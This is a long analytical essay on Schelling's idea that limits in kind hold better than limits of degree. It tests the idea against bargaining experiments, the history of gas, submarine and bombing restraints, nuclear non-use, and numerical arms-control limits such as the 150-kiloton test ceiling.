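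A made-up example shows why the width of the range matters. Suppose missing the threshold costs each player $15, and each unit of reductions costs the player who makes it $1. If the group is one unit short of a known threshold, any player can spend $1 to save $15. Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere within a range of 100 units. One more unit reduces the risk of missing it by only 1 percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to the player who pays for it, so nobody wants to pay. If the range is only 10 units wide, the same unit reduces the risk by 10 percentage points, which is worth $1.50. With these figures, each player has a reason to contribute only if the range is narrower than 15 units.

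These games show that people can coordinate at a point on a scale. Everyone's payoff changed sharply at a number they all knew, so the players did not have to find a difference in kind. They could also talk a little, which helps. But the games don't show that people would hold to an arbitrary number. A cap of 100 missiles is harder to defend than a climate threshold if the 101st missile is no more dangerous than the 100th.

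### Categories against amounts

Yoeli and colleagues looked for evidence that people punish according to categories, as Hoffman and colleagues' model predicts when punishment depends on several observers. They recruited 501 people in the United States and Canada through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for short paid tasks, and had them read five short stories. In one, a government executes between one and ten peaceful protest leaders, and its allies consider how to respond. Some participants instead read a version in which rumours of executions turn out to be unsubstantiated.

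The first death had a large effect, raising participants' rating of how far the government had violated human rights by 1.30 (apparently in standard deviations, which measure how much answers vary from person to person). Each additional death barely changed the rating. Participants thought public condemnation by the allies would make future killings less likely, and they expected about the same benefit whether the government had killed one person or ten.

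Other stories gave similar results, although a few answers depended on the amount. One country's attack on another's island raised support for defending the island by 1.06, and each additional thousand inhabitants raised it by another 0.04. Increasing the population from one thousand to ten thousand therefore had about a third of the effect of the attack. People also thought shoplifting was slightly worse when the stolen item cost more.

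A simpler explanation for why most answers were so flat is that people often find it hard to judge an isolated number. Each participant read only one version of each story, so someone who read about seven deaths had no version with two deaths to compare it with. In another story, participants said how large a gift they would buy a man who volunteers at a soup kitchen. Those answers were nearly as flat, even though a person can buy a gift without waiting for anyone else. Yoeli and colleagues could reply that people carry habits learned from joint punishment into other settings, but the stories don't separate that explanation from difficulty with numbers.

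The stories also compare no executions with some. They suggest that zero is a strong dividing line, as Schelling thought, but they do not test a rule that allows up to five executions and punishes the sixth. People who knew of such a rule might react strongly to the sixth.

A second experiment, with 578 people, used real money. One player chose between a fair die and an unfair one that was more likely to cost their partner money. The partner stood to lose either 25 or 50 cents. Some participants were observers who could pay to reduce the first player's bonus. Others played the partner and could pay to leave the game before the roll. The size of the possible loss had more effect on what people paid to protect themselves than on what they paid to punish (a difference of 0.35 standard deviations, p = 0.025). Choosing the unfair die affected both kinds of payment.

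This fits the idea that punishment follows categories, but the experiment has several weaknesses. Participants who left the game were protecting their own money, while the punishers were reacting to a stranger's loss, and most people would look more closely at an amount that came out of their own bonus. The punishers also acted alone, although in the model categories matter because people need to punish together. There were too few participants to show whether the contrast between punishing and leaving was greater for amounts than for fairness. The category was also partly numerical, since the fair die had three red sides out of six and the unfair one had five, and participants evidently recognised an even chance as a point that stands out on the scale.

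People did pay attention to amounts in a survey on military strikes. Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026), in *Too brutal for war*, asked 1,046 American adults in January 2023 about strikes that varied at random in expected civilian deaths, chance of success and type of weapon. The number of deaths affected support most. Respondents favoured strikes with fewer deaths even when these were less likely to succeed (Peace Research Center Prague, *What makes a weapon too horrific to use?*). The type of weapon also mattered when deaths and chance of success were the same. Respondents most favoured cyberattacks, followed by conventional strikes, cluster munitions, chemical weapons, biological weapons and, last, nuclear weapons. They often preferred a strike with a more acceptable weapon to one that would kill fewer people or be more likely to succeed.

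This supports Schelling's view that people treat nuclear weapons as different for reasons beyond the damage they do, but not the stronger claim that people ignore quantities. The order of the categories is less certain, because an earlier survey by Michal Smetana and colleagues (2023) found more aversion to chemical weapons than to nuclear ones. Surveys like these also measure what people would support, not what they expect an enemy to do, and someone who thinks nuclear weapons are uniquely terrible may not expect an enemy to agree.

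### Strangers, small sums and short games

The players in these bargaining experiments were mostly strangers who made a single decision or met for a minute or two, while rivals in an arms race have much longer. In studies of precedent, Roth and Françoise Schoumaker (1983) and Ken Binmore and colleagues (1993) found that players who had become used to one outcome could keep settling on it. This supports the idea that an arbitrary number can become familiar through practice, but the players had no reason to cheat in secret over many years or to exploit the other side's measurement errors.

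The stakes were also much smaller than in a war, even when Parravano and Poulsen tripled a payoff of a few dollars. High stakes might make governments more careful to keep to an obvious limit, or less willing to accept one that favours the enemy. The players were individuals or pairs, without generals, voters or allies who might object to a concession.

The most direct test of the strict claim would be to give some rivals a limit in kind and others a limit of degree, and see which lasts longer. None of these experiments does this. They also don't use the contest Schelling proposed, in which people try to write identical limits on nuclear weapons, although researchers could run it cheaply with ordinary people in place of governments.

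## Limits in kind in war: which held and which broke

Wars have put limits in kind under far more pressure than any laboratory could. If a difference in kind were enough to make a limit hold, rivals would rarely have broken limits based on a recognised category. The Second World War is an especially useful test because the same governments began it with limits on gas, submarine attacks and the bombing of cities, and only the limit on gas lasted.

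### Gas in two world wars

In 1899, governments meeting at The Hague agreed to ban projectiles that spread asphyxiating gas. The ban failed in the First World War. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) describes the failure in its survey of past limits on weapons. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened 5,730 canisters of chlorine by hand and let the wind carry the gas towards the French and British lines. It killed or injured about 6,000 French soldiers. When France and Britain protested, Germany replied that the Hague ban covered only projectiles. Britain released chlorine a few months later, and soon both sides were firing gas shells.

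The Geneva Protocol of 1925 closed this gap by banning the use of all poisonous gases in war, although many governments reserved the right to use gas against an enemy that used it first. Britain, the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union each had tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas during the Second World War. They destroyed whole cities by other means but almost never used gas against each other in battle.

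Schelling regarded the restraint on gas in the Second World War as a largely tacit agreement on the simplest available rule. He acknowledged that the agreement had antecedents. The Geneva Protocol was a major one, because it had already banned the use of gas in war, so the belligerents did not have to guess where the limit was. The case is therefore weak evidence about how rivals find a limit without talking, but better evidence that they can keep to a simple one while fighting a total war.

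Fear of retaliation explains much of the restraint. Japan used gas against China, which had none. Italy had used it in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, despite having ratified the Geneva Protocol. Germany murdered people in gas chambers but refrained from using gas on the battlefield against enemies that could retaliate with it. If the distinction between gas and other weapons had been enough by itself, it should also have protected people who could not retaliate. But fear of retaliation explains only why the major powers wanted a limit, not why they settled on no gas at all rather than gas against soldiers but not against cities.

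Gas was also less useful than it had seemed in 1915. It killed about 90,000 people in the First World War, less than 1 per cent of the dead, and few of its victims had protective equipment. Scharre and Lamberth think this knowledge was the main difference between the two wars. In 1915, governments were desperate to break a stalemate and did not know what gas could do. By 1939, they expected it to make the war more horrible without changing who won. Gas still had some military value, since soldiers in masks move slowly and shoot badly. Britain planned to use it if Germany invaded, particularly against captured ports where dockworkers would have no protection.

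A third explanation is that armies were not ready to use gas. In *Chemical Warfare* (1968), Frederic Brown argued that the American armed forces never properly absorbed gas into their plans and training, so their leaders had little reason to press for its use. Richard Price saw the stigma against gas as part of the cause. In *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), he argued that armies were unprepared partly because the stigma had led them to expect not to use gas. He traced the modern stigma to the Hague ban, which set gas apart as illegitimate before any army had an effective gas weapon. If he is right, the Hague ban helped the later ban succeed even though the Hague ban itself failed in 1915.

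These explanations are hard to separate. A weapon with little value is easier to condemn, and armies invest less in a weapon that people condemn. During the Second World War, fear, low value, poor preparation and stigma all favoured restraint, so the case cannot show how much the simplicity of "no gas" contributed.

### Submarines and merchant ships

Under the customary law of the sea, a warship could sink an enemy warship without warning, but it had to warn a merchant ship first, and could sink it only in certain circumstances and after providing for the crew's safety. The limit depended on a recognised difference between two kinds of ship, which most captains could tell apart.

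The rules were hard to follow in a submarine. A submarine that surfaced to give a warning lost the advantage of surprise and became easy to ram or shoot, and it had no room for another ship's crew. German submarine commanders still mostly obeyed the rules in the first months of the First World War. Britain then declared the North Sea a military area and blockaded Germany. Germany responded in February 1915 by declaring a zone around the British Isles in which it would sink merchant ships without warning. The United States proposed that both sides use submarines against merchant ships only to stop and search them. Germany agreed, but Britain refused.

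Britain had also begun to arm its merchant ships. It told other governments that the guns were purely defensive, but instructed captains to fire on a submarine that was obviously pursuing them, even if it had not attacked. A merchant ship could now sink a submarine that surfaced to warn it. Germany alternated between restraint and attack until January 1917, when it declared unrestricted submarine warfare.

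Governments restated the old rules in treaties of 1930 and 1936. On the day Britain declared war in September 1939, Hitler ordered German submarines to follow them. Britain armed its merchant ships again, and even unarmed ships could now radio a submarine's position to British warships. Within weeks, Germany was allowing attacks without warning on several classes of merchant ship. The United States, which had protested strongly in 1915, ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

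The line between merchant ships and warships was a weaker limit than a river because the belligerents could change the ships it separated. A merchant ship with a deck gun and a radio was still called a merchant ship, but it did part of a warship's job. Britain could defend each of its measures, and Germany each of its replies, as self-protection.

A complete ban on submarines would have been simpler. Russia proposed one in 1899 and Britain in 1921–22, but too many governments wanted to keep the weapon.

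### The bombing of cities

When war began in September 1939, President Roosevelt asked the European governments to promise not to bomb civilians or unfortified cities. Britain, France and Germany agreed. Germany then bombed Warsaw heavily and argued that this was legal because the city had defences. Hitler was much more careful with Britain, which could strike back, than with Poland, which had little ability to do so. He ordered the air force to attack military and industrial targets in Britain and reserved for himself any decision to bomb civilians in reprisal.

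This limit broke down in stages. At first, British aircraft attacked German ships but not targets on land. In May 1940, German bombers killed about a thousand civilians in Rotterdam, though Allied newspapers reported 30,000 deaths. Britain then began bombing oil plants, railways and factories in Germany. Its bombers were so inaccurate that an attack on a factory was often in practice an attack on the town around it. The Butt Report, a 1941 government review, found that only about a third of the aircraft whose crews claimed to have attacked their target had come within five miles of it.

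On 24 August 1940, several German bombers lost their way at night and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, Hitler promised to eradicate British cities, and Germany began the Blitz. Scharre and Lamberth argue that neither government had decided that bombing cities was in its interest. Each believed it was retaliating, and the limit on bombing cities broke because of accident, miscalculation and anger.

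The difference between military and civilian targets is one of kind, but a government could not tell from a burning street which the enemy had aimed at. In terms of Hoffman and colleagues' model, whether the enemy had aimed at civilians was a yes-or-no question with very unreliable tests. It was much easier to find out whether a shell contained mustard gas.

Leaders also had less control over bombing than over gas. They could keep gas in central stockpiles, but bomber crews had to find their targets at night. Morrow observes in *Order within Anarchy* that the laws of war limit violence only if both states and soldiers follow them.

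Scharre and Lamberth conclude that "no gas" survived mainly because it was simple, while the rules on bombing allowed it in some circumstances and not others. German and Polish troops used gas in a few isolated incidents in Poland, perhaps without authority or by accident, and no gas war followed, which seems to support their conclusion. But Poland collapsed within weeks, so the incidents had little chance to escalate.

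### Legro's test of clear rules

Legro (1997), in *Which norms matter*, compared the three limits to find out whether stronger norms had produced more restraint. He judged each norm by its specificity (how well it defined what was allowed), its durability (how long it had lasted and how it had survived challenges) and its concordance (how widely governments accepted it). Overall, he rated the rules on submarines as the most robust, followed by those on gas and then those on bombing.

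The submarine rules were the most robust norm by these ratings, but they failed first. Germany began to abandon them within weeks. Britain and Germany avoided deliberate attacks on each other's cities for about a year, and the limit on gas lasted throughout the war.

The submarine rules were precise but not simple. Legro credited them with stating exactly what a submarine had to do before it sank a merchant ship, while Scharre and Lamberth saw them as a complicated set of conditions with no focal point comparable to "no gas". Schelling's argument depends on simplicity, so Legro's result does not refute it. But the result does show that a precise rule based on a recognised category can fail very quickly.

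Legro's own explanation was military culture, meaning each armed service's beliefs about how it should fight. A service buys equipment, trains and plans for its preferred kind of war, so in a crisis its leaders are ready to fight that way and tend to recommend it. The Royal Air Force had organised itself around long-range bombing and pressed to do more of it. The German air force had concentrated on supporting the army and was slower to attack cities. German naval officers valued the submarine as a weapon against trade. Gas did not fit the way most armies wanted to fight. Legro inferred each service's culture from planning documents, exercises and internal correspondence, not just from what it did in the war.

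Military Strategy Magazine faults Schelling for leaving organisational and emotional causes out of his theory of bargaining. The criticism is fair for bombing, since the Royal Air Force's enthusiasm for it and Hitler's anger both seem to have mattered.

Military culture does not explain everything either. The American navy had trained its submarines mainly to attack warships, yet it turned them against merchant ships on the first day of its war. Price's argument also poses a problem for Legro's, because the stigma against gas may be part of the reason an army's culture excluded it. In that case, the norm worked through the culture, and treating the two as rival explanations understates the norm's effect.

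### Nuclear weapons since 1945

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Deterrence is the obvious explanation where both sides had nuclear weapons or an ally that did. It works less well for the wars that nuclear powers fought against states that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, such as Britain's war with Argentina in 1982 and the American war against Iraq in 1991. The Soviet Union fought in Afghanistan for nearly ten years and withdrew without using a nuclear weapon.

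In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), Nina Tannenwald argued that a moral prohibition filled this gap. She studied American decisions from 1945 to 1991 and found that officials increasingly treated nuclear use as something a civilised country did not do, even in private discussions. At first, many saw the prohibition as a political obstacle to using nuclear weapons. By 1991, most no longer regarded them as a real option against Iraq.

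The main alternative explanation for the non-use of nuclear weapons is that they were not useful in these wars. Physicists who studied their possible use in Vietnam in 1966 found that they would do little against scattered troops in forests, while American bases would be very vulnerable if the other side obtained similar weapons. Before the 1991 war, staff working at General Colin Powell's request found that destroying an Iraqi division in the desert would take a considerable number of small nuclear weapons, which strengthened his doubts about their practical value. T. V. Paul, in *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009), proposed a weaker restraint than a taboo, in which governments worry about their reputation and about setting a precedent but might still use the weapons if they had enough reason.

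Survey experiments suggest that the American public's aversion to using nuclear weapons is conditional. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to choose between a nuclear and a conventional attack on a terrorist group's nuclear laboratory in Syria. About a fifth preferred the nuclear attack when the two were equally likely to succeed, and about half did when the nuclear attack was twice as likely to succeed. Sagan and Valentino later asked about a war with Iran in which the United States could either invade and lose some 20,000 soldiers or try to force a surrender by dropping a nuclear bomb on a city. Nearly 60 per cent said they would approve of a nuclear attack that killed 100,000 civilians.

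These answers are hard to reconcile with a taboo in the strong sense of something people refuse to consider whatever the benefits. Allison and colleagues' respondents were more opposed to using nuclear weapons, so the result seems to depend on the scenario. The public also does not decide whether to launch, and the officials who do may have thought about precedent for years.

Schelling's argument requires only that people recognise that a nuclear attack would cross a line, and even someone who favours the attack can recognise that. But governments also have little reason to use a small nuclear weapon if a conventional one would have the same effect, so the recognised line may not be the only thing restraining them.

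Military Strategy Magazine quotes Henry Kissinger's remark that it is "never possible to demonstrate why something has not occurred". The length of the record of non-use also makes it look stronger than it is. If nuclear powers had fought 20 wars in which they might have used the weapons, with a 10 per cent chance of use each time, they would still have had about a 12 per cent chance of never using one. If only five of the wars had involved serious temptation, the chance would have been 59 per cent. Eight decades of non-use are therefore compatible with a limit that is fairly likely to fail the next time a government is desperate.

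### The wider record of weapons bans

Scharre and Lamberth's survey covers limits from ancient Indian rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. They argue that a limit needs to be desirable and feasible. A limit is desirable if governments think the weapon's horror outweighs its military value. Its feasibility depends on whether it is clear, whether governments can comply with it and check that others do, and how many of them have to take part. They consider military value the most important influence on whether governments want a limit, and clarity essential to making it work.

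Their summary of past cases gives some support to the idea that clarity matters. They could judge the outcome of 13 bans on using a weapon. Nine largely held, at least in spirit, while four failed or were short-lived. Of three other agreements that regulated a weapon's use without banning it, two failed and one had mixed results.

These figures depend heavily on how one divides the cases. The Hague conferences banned poison and gas projectiles, and Scharre and Lamberth count the poison ban as a success and the gas ban as a failure. They also list the rule against bombing undefended cities as a ban, although they argue elsewhere that it failed because it was only a partial restriction.

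Some successful bans look simpler than they are. The treaty on cluster munitions forbids its members to use them under any circumstances. Its definition then exempts some weapons that scatter explosives, including those with fewer than ten submunitions, if each submunition weighs more than four kilograms and meets several other conditions. Australia made sure the definition would let it keep an artillery shell that releases two submunitions. The drafters created this limit in kind partly by choosing cutoffs for number and weight and giving the banned weapons a single name.

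A declaration signed at St Petersburg in 1868 banned explosive projectiles weighing less than 400 grams. That limit is now obsolete, since armies routinely use grenades and other explosive ammunition below that weight. But the distinction behind it survived, and armies do not generally use bullets designed to explode inside a person.

Even a simple ban can lose support when the weapon becomes more valuable. Scharre and Lamberth noted in 2022 that Finland had already considered leaving the treaty against anti-personnel mines, and that Russia's invasions of Ukraine might lead others to reconsider. In 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states began to withdraw, although the banned category was as clear as before.

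### Advancing without crossing the line

A government can often get much of what it wants without openly breaking a limit. The political scientist Dan Altman studies how states do this with a fait accompli. *Salami Tactics* (2021) defines a fait accompli as a deliberate change to the status quo without the adversary's prior consent. The change may be as small as a longer patrol route or a new fortification. The adversary must then accept it or try to reverse it, which may mean starting a fight.

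Altman's work identifies four weaknesses that a rival can exploit in a red line, a limit that a government threatens to enforce. As listed in War on the Rocks, the line may be arbitrary, imprecise, incomplete or unverifiable. Schelling's advice deals mainly with the first two. A difference in kind makes a line less arbitrary and usually more precise, but the line can still have gaps or be hard to verify. Germany exploited an incomplete line when it released chlorine from canisters. In 1962, President Kennedy warned the Soviet Union against putting offensive missiles in Cuba, but he could not tell that missiles had arrived until an American spy plane photographed them.

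In the Berlin blockade, one of Altman's main cases, a clear limit against shooting kept the peace but did not protect Western access to the city by road. In June 1948, the Soviet Union closed the roads, railways and canals to the western part of the city, which lay deep inside the Soviet zone of Germany. It could do this without attacking anyone, but the Western powers would probably have had to shoot their way through to reopen the roads. Instead, they supplied the city by air, which Soviet forces could have stopped only by shooting down the aircraft. Both sides respected the limit until the blockade ended in May 1949.

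Altman found that faits accomplis were more likely to bring a gain without a war when they did not cross lines against the use of force. He also found that states had more success taking territory by fait accompli than by coercion, as War on the Rocks reports. In slides published by NSI (2018), a research company, he warns that a clear declaration is "no panacea". He often prefers a tripwire, a small force placed where an aggressor cannot advance without attacking it, such as the Western troops in Berlin. A tripwire turns a gradual advance into an obvious attack, but placing one may itself provoke the other side.

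An adversary may also ignore a red line altogether. Altman and Powers (2022) make this point in *When Redlines Fail* about American warnings to Russia as it massed troops on Ukraine's border. They do not recommend giving up red lines, but a government that draws one has to be ready to enforce it.

### Which limits people remember

Hindsight affects these cases as much as it affects Sugden's examples of Hungary and Cuba. If the belligerents had used gas in 1940, a historian could have pointed out that the protocol had no inspections, that many governments had signed it with reservations, and that they disagreed about whether it covered tear gas. If submarines had spared merchant ships, the line between merchant ships and warships might now be a standard example of a focal point.

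Failed tacit limits also tend to go unrecorded. Scharre and Lamberth count three cases of restraint without explicit agreement as successes: Germany's withdrawal of a saw-backed bayonet in the First World War, and American and Soviet restraint over anti-satellite weapons and neutron bombs. A government that held back for a month, hoping its rival would do the same, and then gave up would probably not appear in such a list.

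Governments are also more willing to ban a weapon completely if they do not need it. Suppose there are ten useful weapons and ten useless ones, and that 20 per cent of limits on useful weapons hold, compared with 90 per cent of limits on useless ones, whether the limit is a ban or a partial rule. If governments ban eight of the useless weapons and two of the useful ones, and put partial rules on the rest, 76 per cent of the bans will hold but only 34 per cent of the partial rules. Bans would appear more than twice as effective even though their simplicity made no difference. Nuclear weapons are an exception, since they are extremely powerful and have still gone unused in war since 1945, but governments have been able to keep them for deterrence.

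The detailed comparison of gas, submarines and bombing covers only three limits, all from one war and mostly involving the same governments. The limits differed in clarity, military value, ease of observation and central control, and three cases are too few to tell which difference mattered most. A larger study could ask people who do not know the outcomes to rate the original wording of many limits for simplicity, then check whether, among weapons of similar military value, the simpler limits lasted longer.

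## Numerical limits in arms agreements

Governments have often set numerical limits on weapons, such as caps on the tonnage of a fleet or the force of a test explosion. Some of these limits lasted for more than a decade, which suggests that rivals can keep to differences of degree as well as differences in kind. Nuclear testing allows the best comparison between the two, because governments have both capped the force of test explosions and banned tests entirely.

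### The 150-kiloton ceiling

The first limit on nuclear tests was zero. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958 while they negotiated a ban. During this halt, Schelling argued that a complete stop was more likely to last than a selective one. The halt ended when the Soviet Union resumed testing in the atmosphere in 1961, as *Seismic verification of underground explosions* recounts. In 1963 the three governments banned all tests except those underground.

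The next agreement to set a numerical limit was the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, signed on 3 July 1974, which limited underground weapon tests to 150 kilotons, more than eleven times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. Richard Nixon was due to visit Leonid Brezhnev in Moscow that year, and both governments wanted an agreement that would strengthen their improving relations. *On the "Threshold" Test Ban Treaties of 1974-76* (Timerbaev, 2007) describes how the two delegations drafted the treaty with a blank for the figure and left the leaders to settle it.

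Two governments that could not talk would have had little reason to choose a limit of 150 kilotons. 100 and 200 are also round numbers, and 150 was not the existing level, since both countries had carried out many tests above it in the previous decade, according to a 1976 White House document, *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*.

The limit was due to take effect in March 1976, but neither country had ratified the treaty. According to the Federation of American Scientists, each separately announced that it would observe the limit anyway. The treaty did not enter into force until 11 December 1990, so the two rivals accepted a point on a scale for more than fourteen years without a treaty in force.

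A second treaty, signed in 1976, applied the same ceiling to individual nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, such as digging canals. The U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Between The United States of America and The Union of Soviet* explains that a peaceful device and a weapon use essentially the same technology. A limit based on the kind of explosion would therefore have been weaker than the numerical one, because a government could have tested a 500-kiloton weapon and claimed that it was excavating.

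### How to weigh an explosion from abroad

An underground explosion sends out seismic waves, as an earthquake does. A country that monitors a rival's tests has to detect the waves, work out that a nuclear explosion caused them, and estimate the explosion's yield, or the energy it released. At 150 kilotons the first two steps are easy, but *Seismic methods for verifying test ban treaties* calls the third "remarkably contentious".

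Seismologists estimate an explosion's yield by comparing its seismic waves with those from explosions of known yield. American seismologists relied mainly on explosions at the Nevada test site, where the rock deep underground is unusually hot and absorbs much of the waves' energy. The main Soviet site, in eastern Kazakhstan, lies on cold, solid rock that transmits waves strongly, so a Soviet test looked larger than an American test of equal yield. If seismic magnitude rises by 0.75 for each tenfold increase in yield, and a test in Kazakhstan registers 0.3 magnitude units higher than an equal test in Nevada, an analyst who ignored the difference would estimate a 150-kiloton Soviet test at about 377 kilotons.

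Correcting for the rock still leaves random error. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, expresses this error as a factor. With a factor of 2, an estimate of 150 kilotons means the true yield lies between 75 and 300 kilotons in 95 cases out of 100. Combining independent methods reduces the error because their individual errors partly cancel. Three methods with a factor of 2 each give a combined factor of about 1.5, which most seismologists thought achievable for Soviet tests near the limit. If the two governments calibrated the Soviet site with explosions of known yield, the factor could fall to about 1.3.

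### The quarrel over Soviet tests

In 1987 the Reagan administration reported to Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Critics also argued that nobody could verify compliance. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argues that, because yield estimates could be off by a factor of 2, a legal test of 150 kilotons would occasionally look like one of 300. By the same reasoning, an illegal test of 300 kilotons could look legal.

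Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, blamed the accusations of cheating on a failure to allow properly for the difference between the test sites. The Office of Technology Assessment reached a similar conclusion from the whole series of tests. About 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had best estimates above the 150-kiloton limit, depending on the method. When analysts applied the same methods to American tests, about as many appeared to exceed it. This would be expected if both countries tested up to the limit, since about half of all tests at exactly 150 kilotons will produce estimates above it.

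The critics were right that a single estimate could mislead, but repeated cheating would have been hard to pass off as random error. Suppose the Soviet Union had tested at 200 kilotons every time, and the United States had treated only estimates above 300 as suspicious. With a factor-of-2 uncertainty, each test would have had about a 13 per cent chance of producing a suspicious estimate, and ten tests would have had a 74 per cent chance of producing at least one. However, ten legal tests at 150 kilotons would also have had a 22 per cent chance of producing at least one. Analysts therefore had to consider the pattern of results rather than treat one high estimate as proof.

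The two governments knew that designers cannot predict a weapon's yield exactly, so an understanding that accompanied the treaty allowed for one or two slight, unintended breaches a year. This made the written limit less precise, but it kept an accidental breach from causing a crisis.

Doubts about measurement still delayed ratification. The delay helped these doubts persist, because the treaty's original protocol required the two sides to exchange geological data and the yields of calibration explosions only after the treaty entered into force. Many experts also questioned how useful the reported yields would be, since the other side could not check them independently.

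The Reagan administration proposed measuring larger tests on site with a system called CORRTEX. Engineers lower a cable into a hole beside the one that holds the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushes the cable, and the speed of the crushing indicates the yield. The stated error was a factor of 1.3 for Soviet tests above 50 kilotons, no better than the best seismic methods could achieve at a calibrated site. In 1988 each country measured a test at the other's site. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits these experiments with making ratification possible, and the presidents signed new verification protocols in June 1990.

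Throughout the quarrel, the United States accused the Soviet Union of cheating but continued to observe the limit itself. The limit was high enough for both countries to keep developing new warheads, and testing at 160 kilotons instead of 150 would have gained them little. Each could also enforce the limit alone by resuming larger tests, so neither had to guess whether an ally would join it, as observers must in Hoffman and colleagues' model. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that governments might choose a threshold partly so that tests just above it would not be especially useful. A limit on testing may be easier to keep if crossing it changes little, unlike the threshold in Barrett and Dannenberg's game, where players cooperated because so much changed at that point.

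### What zero yield means

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, bans all nuclear explosions. Several nuclear powers had wanted to permit very small ones but disagreed about how small. American officials favoured a limit of a few pounds of TNT, while some other governments wanted limits measured in tons. In 1995 France and the United States backed a limit of zero, and the others eventually accepted it. Schelling's reasoning fits this episode well, although these governments could communicate freely.

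Even a limit of zero needs a definition, and the treaty does not give one. Scientists at the American test site use chemical explosives to compress small amounts of plutonium in experiments they call subcritical. NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) explains the term by describing the experiments as starting no nuclear chain reaction. More precisely, some atoms split, but on average each causes fewer than one other to split, so the reaction dies out. The American standard of "zero yield" forbids a reaction that sustains itself, even if it releases less energy than a firework.

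The difference between no nuclear yield and some is a real physical break, but outsiders can barely observe it. During the testing halt of 1958 to 1961, scientists at Los Alamos ran experiments whose nuclear yield was less than a pound of TNT, and the American government did not count them as tests. A seismometer in another country could not have distinguished them from small chemical blasts.

Larger explosions can also escape notice. In 1988 virtually all experts thought existing methods could monitor a limit of 10 kilotons, even if the other side was determined to cheat. Below that, a tester might muffle the explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, a technique called decoupling. Below 1 or 2 kilotons, the Office of Technology Assessment found no convincing evidence that analysts could reliably tell a muffled test from the many small earthquakes and industrial blasts of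 similar size. It concluded that a complete ban might still be worth having if its benefits mattered more than the tests that went undetected. Monitoring has improved since then, but some explosions will always be too small to identify.

### The accusations of 2025 and 2026

In late 2025, President Trump said Russia and China were secretly testing nuclear weapons and that the United States would test "on an equal basis". His energy secretary then said the planned American tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

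The accusation against China became more specific in February 2026. Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, said China had carried out a "yield-producing" test in June 2020 and used decoupling to hide it, according to NDTV's *12 Seconds Apart*. His colleague Christopher Yeaw said a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 tremor from China's test site, about 450 miles away, and that the tremor was almost certainly an explosion.

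Ben Dando of NORSAR, a Norwegian organisation that monitors nuclear tests, told NPR that the ratios between the seismic waves were consistent with an explosion. But the signal was weak and came from only one station, so he could not rule out a natural event. The organisation that runs the treaty's monitoring network had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart and could not determine their cause with confidence. China called the accusation groundless.

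On 30 September 2026, the United States set off an underground chemical explosion to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests (*US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear*, The Straits Times, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes the explosion as an imitation of a decoupled nuclear test. The United States, which had made the accusation, evidently still thought its detection methods needed improvement.

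A limit of zero has been easier to agree on than a small number but harder to check than a large one. In the 1980s, everyone knew that the Soviet Union had set off a nuclear explosion and the argument was about its size, whereas in 2026 the dispute was over whether an explosion had happened at all.

The ban has nevertheless restrained full-scale testing. The United States last tested in 1992 and China last acknowledged a test in 1996, although neither has ratified the treaty and it is not in force. Only North Korea is known to have tested this century. A test small enough to hide is also less useful to a weapons designer, though not worthless. The record therefore does not show that a limit of zero holds better than a limit of 150 kilotons. The 150-kiloton limit lasted through years of mutual suspicion. The limit of zero broke down in 1961 but has since lasted much longer.

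### Tons of warship

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the fleets of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships each and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. It also limited each new battleship to 35,000 tons and each cruiser to 10,000.

The negotiators began from existing fleets, but Japan wanted seven-tenths of the American total instead of six-tenths. American codebreakers were reading Japan's telegrams and learned that it would accept six-tenths. This allowed the American delegation to hold firm at an otherwise unremarkable ratio.

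The parties to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 defined a ship's tonnage as its weight when ready for sea, without fuel or reserve water for its boilers. They had no inspectors. Each navy reported its own figures, and each government could answer a violation by building more ships. The navies scrapped or cancelled many battleships, and an extra one would have been hard to hide. A ship's weight was easier to misstate, and several Italian and Japanese cruisers exceeded the 10,000-ton limit, some by well over a thousand tons. In 1936, British dockyard workers at Gibraltar repaired the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* and found that she was over the limit.

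The treaty ended because Japan's leaders would no longer accept a smaller fleet than the American and British ones. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would withdraw, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. Neither these excesses nor the rush to build cruisers just under 10,000 tons, whose numbers the treaty had left unlimited, destroyed it. Japan objected to the terms, and a ratio based on some more natural distinction would have offended it just as much if it had left the Japanese navy inferior.

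### SALT II without ratification

Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed the SALT II treaty in June 1979. It limited each side to 2,400 long-range missile launchers and bombers, a ceiling that was to fall to 2,250. No more than 1,320 of these could be bombers with cruise missiles or launchers for missiles with multiple warheads. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate to put off ratification, and the treaty never came into force.

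Both governments observed much of the unratified SALT II treaty. The Soviet Union kept about 2,500 launchers and bombers, roughly its level at signing, instead of making the cuts that the overall ceiling required. But both sides stayed within the limits on missiles with multiple warheads. In 1985 the United States retired an old missile submarine when a new one began sea trials, to stay within one of those limits.

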